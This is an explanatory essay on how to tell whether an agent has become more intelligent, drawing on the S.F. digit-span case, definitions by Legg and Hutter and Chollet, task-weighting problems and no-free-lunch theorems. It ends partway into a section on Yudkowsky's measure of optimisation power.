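# How to tell whether an agent has become more intelligent

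## What intelligence, task performance and improvement mean

Intelligence, in the broad sense, is an agent's ability to solve problems, learn, and reach goals in many different circumstances. An agent is anything that acts towards goals, such as a person, an animal or a machine. Psychologists have tested intelligence in people for more than a century, and AI researchers now test their systems in similar ways. People in both fields often claim that an agent has become more intelligent, for example a child after a year of school or an AI model after a new round of training. The evidence is nearly always a better score on some test, which can come from greater intelligence or from practice at the tested task. The best-known example of practice raising a score is a student called S.F. in the psychological literature.

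S.F. was an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University with average memory and intelligence for a college student. In May 1978, the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson began paying him to do a digit-span task. An experimenter read out random digits, one per second, and S.F. repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after an error. Most people manage about seven digits. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) reports that S.F. went from 7 to about 80 with over 250 hours of practice across two years. *Can short-term memory be trained?* (Norris, Hall and Gathercole, 2019) gives his peak as 79, and *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) gives it as 82.

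His memory for letters did not change. When the experimenters switched him from digits to consonants after three months of practice, his span fell back to about six. *Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) reports "no transfer".

The explanation is that S.F. remembered more digits by using techniques that don't help with a string of consonants. For four days he repeated the digits to himself, reached eight or nine, and told the experimenters that he could go no further. On the fifth day his span jumped. He was a serious long-distance runner, and he had begun to hear digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, "near world-record mile time". Later he added ages for groups that could not be times, so 893 became a very old man of 89.3. He also worked out a fixed arrangement of groups, and then of groups of groups, which let him recall the coded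 times in order.

Psychologists used memory span as an index of short-term memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about, and they regarded the size of that store as a basic limit on reasoning. Span correlates with intelligence test scores, and some researchers had proposed it as a fundamental measure of intelligence. By that measure, S.F. became much more intelligent, since his span rose from average to four times the highest then on record. But his letter span suggests that the measure was flawed, at least for him.

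### Tasks, gains and transfer

A *task* is a problem or activity with a rule for scoring how well an agent does it. *Performance* is the score an agent gets on a task under given conditions. A *task set* is the collection of tasks used to compare several agents, or one agent at two different times.

A *specific gain* is better performance only on the practised task and its close variants. S.F.'s gain was specific, though it extended to some variants. Chase and Ericsson also had him memorise a grid of 50 digits, a task two famous memory experts had done. After about six months of practice at digit span, he was at least as fast as the experts, and after a year and a half he was substantially faster. A *general gain* is better performance across many different tasks, including ones the agent has not practised.

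*Transfer* is improvement on an unpractised task caused by practice on another task. It is *near* if the two tasks are alike and *far* if they are not. Norris and colleagues found clear near transfer when people practised spotting a change of colour in an array of squares. These people also improved more at spotting a change of angle in an array of lines than people who had practised a different memory task. Even so, it is unclear whether their visual memory had grown or they had learned a routine that happens to suit both displays.

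To look for transfer, an experimenter needs a *held-out task*, one that is kept for testing and never used in training. A comparison group matters too, because people often do better the second time they take a test. The same trial by Norris and colleagues had both. They randomly assigned 80 adults to four groups of 20. One group practised digit span on a tablet for 20 sessions, another practised recalling the order in which circles lit up, another did the colour task, and the last did no training. Everyone took a letter-span test before and after.

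Digit practice raised digit span by 18%. The digit group's letter score (a weighted count of items recalled) rose from about 331 to 404, while the circle group's rose from 320 to 333. This difference suggests transfer from digits to letters but was not statistically significant, because the p-value was 0.04 and the researchers had set a threshold of 0.007 to account for their many comparisons. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, was about 1.2, too close to 1 to favour either. Norris and colleagues describe a lack of transfer, but "unproven" seems more accurate, since they calculated that groups of this size gave them only a 55% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. S.F.'s case is clearer in one respect, because his digit span grew more than tenfold, so even slight transfer to letters should have been visible.

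### Success at tasks, or a capacity behind it

Whether a specific improvement counts as a gain in intelligence depends on the definition used. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70, drawn from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Many define intelligence by success at tasks. The psychologist Edwin Boring, for example, wrote that "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." Others define it as a capacity within the agent and treat success only as evidence of it. The psychologist Cyril Burt described a general capacity that "enters into everything the child says or does or thinks", so a lack of it would show to some degree in almost everything the child attempted.

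Boring's definition has the awkward implication that S.F. became more intelligent if the test included digit span, as many did. Burt's definition implies that he did not, which is the conclusion most people would want. If S.F. had improved a capacity that enters into everything, he should also have been able to remember more letters, and he wasn't.

Legg and Hutter themselves define intelligence by success, but they require breadth. They say it measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they have also turned this idea into a formula. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, adopted a version of this definition. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* argues that performance is usually what people care about, and that anyone can measure it from outside without first settling how the agent achieves it. The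 same measure can then apply to an insect, a person and a computer. MIRI adds that if two agents achieve equally much, the one that uses fewer resources is more intelligent.

Definitions of this kind are comparative. Eighty digits is a remarkable score only because other people manage seven. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) repeats Lee Cronbach's textbook definition of a psychological test as "a systematic procedure for comparing the behaviour of two or more ...". The same procedure can compare one person's behaviour now with their behaviour two years later. The result is a ranking on a particular set of tasks, and a different set may give a different ranking.

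Averaging scores across tasks can give a misleading measure of intelligence. Suppose an examiner uses ten tasks, one of them digit span, and writes each score as a multiple of the average person's. Before practice, S.F. scores 1 on every task. Afterwards he scores about 11 on digit span and 1 on the other nine, so his average is about 2. By this measure, he has become twice as intelligent. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on choices the examiner made before the test about which tasks to include, how much each should count, and what units to add them up in.

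A definition by inner capacity avoids this absurdity, but nobody can observe the capacity directly. Chase and Ericsson had to argue for their view of S.F.'s short-term memory from several indirect signs. He almost always coded digits in groups of three or four, and he almost never tried to rehearse more than six at once. In one experiment he recited the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds between hearing a list and recalling it. If he had been holding the whole list in short-term memory, this should have wiped out most of it, but he lost only the last few digits. From these signs and the letter result, they concluded that his short-term memory held three or four units both before and after practice, and that the rest of the list was in long-term memory.

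Gignac and Szodorai try to join the two approaches. They define human intelligence as the "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" by perceptual and cognitive processes. The goal must be novel because a task can reveal this capacity only while the agent has not practised it. After 250 hours of practice, digit span was no longer novel to S.F., so Gignac and Szodorai class his feat as expertise. The same test can therefore be a fair measure of intelligence for a beginner and a poor one for somebody who has trained on it.

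An advocate of the success view could object that a learned technique is as good as any other source of ability, and that someone with a technique for everything would be very intelligent. That seems right, and it shows that the two approaches are closer in practice than they sound, because under both approaches the problem with S.F.'s technique is that it works for digits and little else.

There is evidence that human abilities have something broad in common. When psychologists give many people a range of mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others, whether the tests involve words, shapes, numbers or memory. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The statistical factor that summarises these positive correlations is called *g*, for general intelligence. It describes differences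 between people, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen insisted that nobody could find it by studying one person alone. People with long digit spans also tend to reason well, but lengthening one person's digit span will not necessarily improve his reasoning. A better score on a test that correlates with *g* is therefore weak evidence of a general gain, particularly if the agent has practised that test.

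### Three claims, and the question of cause

"It has become more intelligent" can cover three different claims, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the agent does better on some tasks. Comparing its scores on those tasks at two times, under the same conditions, is enough to establish this. Nobody disputes that S.F. improved in this sense.

A stronger claim is that the agent has become more capable in general. To support it, an evaluator needs to find gains on many tasks from a wide, held-out set. S.F.'s letter span is strong evidence against a general gain, because consonants are very similar to digits, and an improvement that doesn't transfer from one to the other is unlikely to extend to geometry or vocabulary. This is still an inference from one similar task. A direct check would compare his scores on a broad set of tests before and after the two years.

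The remaining claim is that the agent has become better at improving itself. Some definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection treat improvement as central to intelligence. Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI researcher Roger Schank wrote that it "means getting better over time". But an agent that gets better at a constant rate has not become better at improving. The relevant evidence is whether the agent gains more than it used to from the same amount of effort on something new.

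S.F. improved his own method, and his record suggests but does not establish that he also became better at improving it. He stalled at about 18 digits because he could not keep more than three or four groups in order. He then began to arrange the groups in a hierarchy, and his span rose again. Later he stalled once more and added another level. Each of these changes was *self-improvement*, a change for the better that an agent makes to itself. They would have been *recursive self-improvement* only if they had also made him better at finding further improvements. One could have tested that by giving him new material, such as playing cards, at the end of the two years and comparing how long he and a beginner took to build a system for it. The letter test showed that S.F. had no system for letters ready that day, but it did not measure how quickly he could have made one.

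An agent can also have general capability without the ability to improve itself, or the reverse. Training an AI model on more data might improve its results on every task its developers try, yet leave it unable to change anything about itself. A student who has just learned how to study well may not yet know more about any subject. Part of the interest in AI systems is in whether they will become able to improve themselves without human help, and high scores across many tasks are not enough to show that they can.

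Who or what caused the improvement is a separate question for all three claims. Chase and Ericsson later recruited another accomplished runner, D.D., and taught him S.F.'s system, which he adapted. He reached 68 digits in 286 sessions and 106 after another 350 hours. The scores alone don't show that S.F. invented the system and D.D. was taught it. An AI system's improvement has more possible causes, including the developers, the computing power they pay for, the harness (the software around a model that turns it into a working agent) and the system's own work.

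Finding the cause usually takes an experiment that removes it. Chase and Ericsson did this with S.F. when his average was about 16 digits. They gave him lists that he could not turn into running times, and his span dropped by about 20%. When they gave him lists made up entirely of possible running times, it rose by more than 25%.

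## Choosing the tasks and how much each counts

An evaluator can sometimes tell that an agent has improved without deciding how much each task matters. If the later agent does at least as well on every task and better on at least one, its weighted average score rises whatever the weights, as long as they are all positive. Economists call this a Pareto improvement. For example, a pupil who gains ten marks in arithmetic and loses none in other subjects has improved at school tests, whether or not arithmetic matters more than spelling.

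A change to an agent seldom moves its scores on every task in the same direction. Suppose a change is equally likely to raise or lower the score on each task, independently of the others. With four tasks, the chance that all the scores move in the same direction is 1 in 8. With ten tasks it is 1 in 512, and with twenty about 1 in 500,000. Real scores tend to rise together, so uniform results are more common than this, but they still become rarer as the task set grows, and a claim about intelligence needs a large set. Measurement error adds to the problem, because a chance drop of one point on a single task is enough to break an otherwise uniform improvement.

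The widest task set contains every computable environment. An *environment* is whatever an agent acts in and gets rewards from, such as a game or a job, and it is computable if a program could simulate it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no agent does at least as well as another in all of these environments and better in at least one. If two agents act differently at some point, a programmer can write an environment that leads both to that point, then gives the first agent the maximum reward forever and the second nothing. Another environment can do the reverse, so each agent beats the other in some environment. Nobody would put such contrived environments in a real test, but the proof means that an evaluator who keeps widening the task set will eventually have to weigh losses against gains.

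### A worked example

Suppose an AI system scores 60 out of 100 on each of four tasks: programming, arithmetic, summarising and translation. After more training, it scores 90 on programming, 60 on arithmetic, and 50 on both summarising and translation. If the four tasks count equally, its average rises from 60 to 62.5. If programming has a weight of 0.1 and the others 0.3 each, its average falls from 60 to 57.

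Both calculations are correct. The average changes by 30 times the weight of programming, minus 10 times the combined weight of summarising and translation, so it rises only if programming has more than a third as much weight as those two together. If the other three tasks share the remaining weight equally, programming needs a weight above 2/11, or about 0.18. An evaluator who gives programming a fifth of the total will report an improvement, and one who gives it a sixth will report a decline. Publishing this threshold is more informative than publishing either average, because readers can then apply their own view of how much programming matters.

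Even when every test has equal weight, the average depends on how the evaluator divides up the tasks. If a system scores 90 on programming, 50 on summarising, 50 on translation and 60 on a fourth task, its average is 62.5. Splitting programming into two tests, one for each of two programming languages, raises the average to 68 if the system scores 90 on both. Splitting summarising and translation into three tests each instead, with a score of 50 on every one, lowers it to 56.25, though the system is the same. If merging near-duplicate tests reverses a verdict, that verdict was a result of how the tests were divided, not of the agent's ability.

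### Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter tried to find weights for their "wide range of environments" that do not depend on anyone's taste. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give this formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, Υ(π) is its *universal intelligence*, and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1, so no environment can dominate the sum just because its rewards are larger.

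V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent earns a reward for guessing the number of heads. The best guess with fair coins is always one, which is right half the time, but if the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. The agent can learn the goal from the rewards, as a dog does, so it does not need to understand instructions.

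K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed theoretical computer called the reference machine. The environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with each extra bit, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits.

Legg and Hutter had to give some environments more weight than others, because there are infinitely many and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and universal intelligence likewise rewards agents that expect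 the simpler pattern.

The weights depend only on how long an environment takes to describe, and a simple environment is not necessarily an easy one. An environment with an elaborate structure can also be trivially easy, if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The formula ranks some agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played superbly but could do nothing else, and chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. They are less sure about people, but suggest that a person's universal intelligence may not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain deals with information from human senses.

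Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. José Hernández-Orallo developed a related but usable test, the C-Test, from a computable measure of complexity that also takes running time into account. Test-takers work out how a sequence of letters continues. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. People have taken the test with plausible results, but it covers only spotting patterns and doesn't require anyone to act.

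Another problem with the weights, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, is that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text. If an agent already does well in such simple environments and then learns to run a hospital, its score may hardly change. Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent with a very high score must also do reasonably well in many complex environments. That helps distinguish a capable agent from an incapable one, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a capable agent has improved.

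### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. This usually matters little for Kolmogorov complexity, because a translation program lets one machine run programs written for another. Switching machines therefore changes the complexity of anything by at most the length of the translation program.

In universal intelligence, however, complexity is in the exponent of an environment's weight, so a 20-bit translation program can change that weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that using a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if evaluators chose among simple machines.

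Leike and Hutter worked out how bad the effect can get for AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible universal intelligence on a given reference machine. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. One computable environment gives no reward, forever, to an agent that goes left first, and the maximum reward, forever, to an agent that does anything else. Suppose this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight, and the remaining 0.1% is divided among all environments in the original proportions. Every environment still has positive weight, as the theory requires. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.999.

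Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. In 2015 they called the measure "entirely subjective", though Legg and Hutter had listed objectivity among its strengths in 2007.

A defender can object that these weights are rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their proofs are unnatural. But a natural machine is hard to define. Markus Müller tried to identify one by how easily machines can simulate each other, and found that his method doesn't produce an answer. Another idea is to accept only machines that need a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but then somebody must choose the standard.

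The result leaves open whether all sensible machines would give the same ranking, and nobody has shown that they would. For judging improvement, it has the same consequence as the four-task example. Any two agents that behave differently each do better on some tasks, so some weights will favour the earlier agent and others the later one. Universal intelligence replaces the choice of weights with a choice of machine, which is harder to notice and argue about.

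### No free lunch

If the set of possible tasks is finite, we can count every task equally, but then all agents get the same overall score. Results of this kind are called *no-free-lunch theorems*. David Wolpert proved the first of them for learning from examples, and he and William Macready published versions for search problems in 1997.

A small case with two inputs, A and B, shows why. The answer for each input is yes or no, so only four functions are possible. A predictor sees the answer for A and must guess the answer for B. The table gives the results of three predictors on each function.

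| Answer for A | Answer for B | Guesses "same as A" | Guesses "opposite of A" | Always guesses yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | right | wrong | right |
| yes | no | wrong | right | wrong |
| no | yes | wrong | right | right |
| no | no | right | wrong | wrong |

Each predictor is right for two of the four functions. A cleverer rule would do no better, because the answer for A leaves two possible functions, one with yes for B and one with no, and any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true with a million inputs, as long as the predictor's score depends only on inputs it has not seen.

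Now suppose yes-yes and no-no each occur 40% of the time, and the two mixed functions 10% each. The predictors have not changed, but the one that guesses "same as A" is now right 80% of the time because the functions it predicts correctly are more common. The one that guesses the opposite is right 20% of the time, and the one that always guesses yes is right half the time.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares a scientist who picks the prediction method that did best on held-back data with a rival who picks the one that did worst. If all problems count equally, the rival's predictions are just as good on average. Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct a problem on which the rival wins, and that no scientist would choose methods that way. So scientists must be assuming something about which problems the world contains, though nobody has managed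 to state the assumption precisely.

The theorems rule out superiority over all tasks weighted equally, but Wolpert treats equal weights as a mathematical tool and does not recommend them. The theorems still allow one agent to be better than another at the tasks a particular world presents, which is what people normally mean when they say that a student or an AI system has improved. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes this point by comparing AIXI with Google's self-driving system. The self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but a passenger should choose it.

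Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all search methods perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's answers among its inputs always gives another function in the set. For example, suppose each function assigns yes or no to two inputs, A and B, and the aim is to find a yes in as few looks as possible. If the set consists of yes-no and no-yes, looking at A first is as good on average as looking at B first. If it consists of yes-yes and yes-no, looking at A first is better because it always finds a yes immediately. Igel and Toussaint argue that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation.

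Bruce Edmonds argued that the no free lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem does not apply because their weights are not equal. They are right, but this does not show that their weights are correct. Wolpert makes the same point about unequal weights in general. A world where the mixed functions are common is as uneven as one where they are rare, but it favours the opposite predictor. An evaluator therefore has to justify the particular weights chosen.

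### Rival task sets

Proposals for what should count differ partly because people want to measure intelligence for different purposes. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions, based on IQ tests, complex problem solving, reward, adaptation to an environment, efficiency of learning (François Chollet's approach) and prediction. Chen judges them by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria for replacing an everyday concept with a precise one: how close the replacement stays to ordinary use, how exact and simple it is, and how much science it makes possible. Carnap held that such a replacement can be more or less satisfactory, but not strictly right or wrong. Chen prefers a definition that combines predicting the future with benefiting from the prediction.

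Legg and Hutter chose simple environments, which can be defined exactly and depend little on human culture. But this choice fits the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" less well, since few people who call a doctor or a chess player intelligent are thinking of how that person would do in an environment defined by a 50-bit program.

A task set based on human mental abilities is closer to ordinary use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes one to measure how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence, a system that can match the full range of human thought. Shane Legg is one of the researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind. The paper lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text and movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions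 such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. An AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same held-out tests. The system's result in each faculty would be the percentage of people it beats.

The ten results form a profile with no overall total, so no one has to decide whether memory matters more than social cognition. A system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties is ahead of the median person however the faculties are weighted. But someone must still combine the scores from different tests within each faculty. If a system gets better at recalling facts and worse at recalling conversations, its memory score could rise or fall depending on how much each test counts.

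Human abilities can also be a poor guide to other kinds of agent. In 2007 Legg and Hutter objected that a program could combine separate tricks for number sequences, shapes and analogies, get a respectable IQ score, and be almost useless at anything else. Burnell and colleagues try to prevent this with private test questions in varied formats, checked by an independent party. If a system's reasoning score drops sharply when the same problems appear in a new format, the earlier score came from a trick. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human abilities may not matter for machines, and that machines may have abilities people lack.

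Economically useful work is an attractive alternative because an evaluator could weight each task by how much employers already pay for it or how many hours people already spend on it. The result would bear directly on what an agent can do for a business. Burnell and colleagues regard tests of real work as a complement to tests of mental abilities. They think the former help to predict economic effects and to decide whether a system is ready for a particular use, while tests of abilities help to explain why it fails.

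Pay has obvious defects as a measure of intelligence. Looking after one's own child at home is unpaid, so it would have a weight of zero. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. If machines make translation cheap, the weight of translation falls, and a good translator's score falls with it. This error shows up as a change in the score without any change in the agent's results on the individual tasks. Fixing the weights at one year's prices prevents it, but the weights then gradually stop reflecting the current economy, which was the reason for using pay.

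The remaining option is to judge an agent by its own goals. James Albus, an engineer whose definition Legg and Hutter quote, defined success as achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. This seems fair to agents that do not care about the evaluator's tests, such as a cat that ignores a puzzle but may be good at getting what it wants.

But an agent scored on its own goals can raise its score by adopting easier ones. Legg and Hutter have the environment supply the rewards for a related reason. An agent in complete control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. Goals also differ so much between agents that comparing how well each agent meets its own may become absurd. Legg and Hutter note that if the goal is to have as many offspring as possible, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. An evaluator can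 detect that an agent has only lowered its goals by also testing it on fixed goals that it didn't choose, because its scores on those will not have changed.

An evaluator should choose among these sets based on the claim being tested. Weighting tasks by pay is reasonable for a claim about replacing office workers but bad for one about a child's development. The evaluator should fix the tasks and weights before seeing the later scores, because otherwise it is too easy to find weights that give the preferred answer, as the four-task example shows.

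### Intelligence as relative to context

Some philosophers doubt that any task set could yield a general ranking of agents. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context. The context can include the surroundings, other agents, language and technology.

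Barack and Jaegle compare an agent in its context to a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket. The circuit has a disposition to light any bulb screwed into it, but none of its parts has that disposition alone, because removing any of the three leaves the bulb dark. In the same way, an agent's performance will generally change if its context does, so they conclude that the agent alone does not have the disposition to perform well. They infer that intelligence is particular to tasks and that there is no common scale for different agents. They write that comparison across niches, cultures or even individuals is "at best challenging and at worst incoherent".

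S.F.'s digit span supports their view, since it depended on lists that suited his knowledge of running. The view also fits Wolpert's finding that an algorithm's success depends on how well it matches the problems it is applied to.

Claims of improvement can still be meaningful. An evaluator who compares one agent at two times can keep the context the same, so the comparison doesn't need a scale that covers people, bats and chess computers. Agents also differ in how much they depend on context, which an evaluator can test by changing it. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. The ability to cope with such changes is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. Still, Barack and Jaegle's argument is a good reason to state the context along with the result,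 and to be suspicious of any claim that an agent is more intelligent in every context.

### Measuring generality instead

Another response is to stop trying to measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators of AI language models should measure *generality*, meaning how broadly and reliably a model performs across tasks. They distinguish generality from two assumptions that often accompany it: stability, the assumption that some fixed set of tasks will always represent ability, and realism, the assumption that good performance comes from a real inner property called intelligence.

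They define a model's generality as its expected score on a task drawn at random from a distribution Q over tasks. They imagine three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo to show that neither of the other assumptions is necessary. One engineer optimises for all three sports. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" that would explain success at all three, and finds that the sports have incompatible requirements. The example illustrates their position but does not prove it, since they stipulate that the sports conflict.

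Their evidence from real models is that rankings differ from test to test. Models that do better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often used to test machine intelligence, do not reliably do better on LMArena, which ranks models by what people prefer, or on practical tasks such as extracting information from text. This is a good reason not to treat a puzzle score as a measure of everything, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence does not exist, because people's preferences between answers depend on style as well as ability.

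Dhar and colleagues also give a statistical argument for using many tasks. If the tasks are an independent random draw from Q, testing on n of them instead of one cuts the error in the estimated average by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks give an estimate about ten times as precise as one task does. This improvement isn't guaranteed if the evaluator picked the tasks for convenience.

They answer the objection that developers already train models on many tasks by saying that evaluators still draw conclusions from single kinds of test. They also answer the objection that a specialised system is often good enough, saying that such systems tend to break when their tasks change. This is a reason to want generality in a changing job, but a weaker one for a machine that will only ever sort letters.

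The third objection is that intelligence is real, which explains why people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Dhar and colleagues reply that tasks can overlap in what they require, which would produce the same correlations without any single underlying capacity. They conclude that the concept of intelligence adds nothing useful to evaluation. A realist could answer that the concept would be useful if it helped to predict performance outside Q. A common capacity would give a basis for such predictions, which averages over Q do not. The definition of generality does not settle whether AI systems have such a capacity, so that has to be tested by experiment.

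A more basic difficulty is that Q is a set of weights that evaluators must choose. Dhar and colleagues ask them to use a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but a sample must be representative of something, and basing it on pay, human abilities or simplicity would give a different Q in each case. Their average has nearly the same form as universal intelligence, with Q in place of the weights for simplicity. Because an average can also rise through improvement on one task, as S.F.'s would have done, they supplement it with Hernández-Orallo's measure of how a system's successes are spread across levels of difficulty. Evaluators who add this measure still have to choose Q. The AI system whose scores went from 60, 60, 60, 60 to 90, 60, 50, 50 has a higher expected score if Q makes the four tasks equally likely, and a lower one if only one task in ten is programming.

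## Holding practice, knowledge, tools and computing power fixed

Even when the tasks and their weights stay the same, an agent's score can rise for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. The agent may have practised the test, learned facts needed to answer the questions, gained better tools, or used more computation on each answer. An evaluator who suspects one of these can hold it constant across the two tests, or vary it and measure how much the score changes.

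Evaluators usually control for practice by testing agents on held-out tasks. If none exist, they can give the earlier and later agents the same amount of practice before testing them. Neither control makes sense when the claim is about trained performance. An airline, for example, wants to know how well a pilot lands after flight school.

An evaluator can control for knowledge by supplying the necessary facts with the questions, or by asking only about things that every test-taker knows. Neither method is suitable for examining doctors, who have to remember facts about drugs. Controlling for knowledge can also hide a real gain, because some knowledge makes an agent better at learning. For example, a child who has learned to read can learn from books, but a test without text would not detect this improvement.

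Tools are easy to equalise in principle, by giving every person the same calculator or running every AI model in the same harness. Taking all tools away also equalises them, but the evaluator then cannot detect an improvement in choosing and using tools, which is much of what an engineer does.

Holding computing power fixed means giving each agent the same budget, such as a number of minutes, dollars or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model produces). Systems that look alike can use very different amounts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one visual puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. A single budget can be unfair because making good use of extra time is also a valuable ability. Testing each agent at several budgets is more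 informative. If the later agent scores higher at every one, extra computation does not explain the gain.

### How data and built-in knowledge buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that most tests of AI had controlled for none of this. He starts with chess, which impresses us in people because nobody is born knowing it, so a strong player must have learned it with a general ability that could have been used to learn many other skills. But a machine can play well because its developers wrote their own knowledge of the game into the program, or because they supplied so many examples that it hardly had to generalise.

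Chollet illustrates the second route with a program that only stores situations and the right response to each. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar one in its table and copies the response. The program can barely generalise, and more data does not change that. Yet with enough examples it can play any video game for which its developers can generate unlimited data, because every new situation will be close to a stored one. Chollet concludes that developers can produce as much skill as they like at a known task, so that skill is weak evidence of the machine's intelligence.

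His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

A broad enough test would expose such a system if it had only one added skill, as the letter test exposed S.F., but developers can add more skills in the same way. A high score on a broad test is therefore good evidence of intelligence only if the developers did not know in advance which tasks it would contain.

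Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. His formula, slightly simplified, is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill the system must reach on a task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course, so a system that only sometimes succeeds gets a lower score.

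The other three quantities measure information using Kolmogorov complexity. Each is a fraction of the length of a *solution*, the shortest program that performs the task well enough.

- P, for priors, is how much of the solution the system already contains before training.
- E, for experience, is how much relevant new information it receives during training. Repetition counts only if the system still needed it, so slow learners accumulate more experience on the same course.
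- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is how much of the solution is still missing from the initial system combined with the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

Chollet gives an example of that last gap. Suppose a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails if the next number is −0.1, labelled "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets this right. If the shortest rule that fits the training examples also worked on everything that followed, the generalisation difficulty would be zero and the task would add nothing to the system's intelligence.

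Suppose two systems reach the required level on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.3, each after experience of 0.2. One began with priors of 0.1 and the other with priors of 0.4. If ω and θ are both 1 and training always succeeds, the first scores 0.3/(0.1 + 0.2) = 1 and the second scores 0.3/(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.5. The first is twice as intelligent on this measure, though they are equally skilled, because it began with lower priors.

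The definition classifies S.F. correctly, since by the end he already had a nearly complete solution to the digit-span task. How it classifies the child who learns to read is less clear. Chollet regards assumptions about how to learn as part of intelligence and does not want to penalise them, so he separates them from knowledge of the world. But he concedes that the boundary is subjective, since knowledge also helps a learner acquire skills.

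Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate universal intelligence. The evaluator also still has to choose the tasks and their values. In practice, Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge. The evaluator picks a level of skill that all of them can reach and finds out which one needs the least experience to reach it.

### Efficiency or finished skill

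Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had made efficiency part of intelligence eleven years earlier, but he counted different resources. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he proposed measuring how well an agent gets what it wants by the fraction of possible outcomes that it would rank at least as high as the one it achieved. A smaller fraction means more optimisation. If only four of 1,024 possible outcomes rank that high, the fraction is 1 in 256, which is 8 bits of optimisation.

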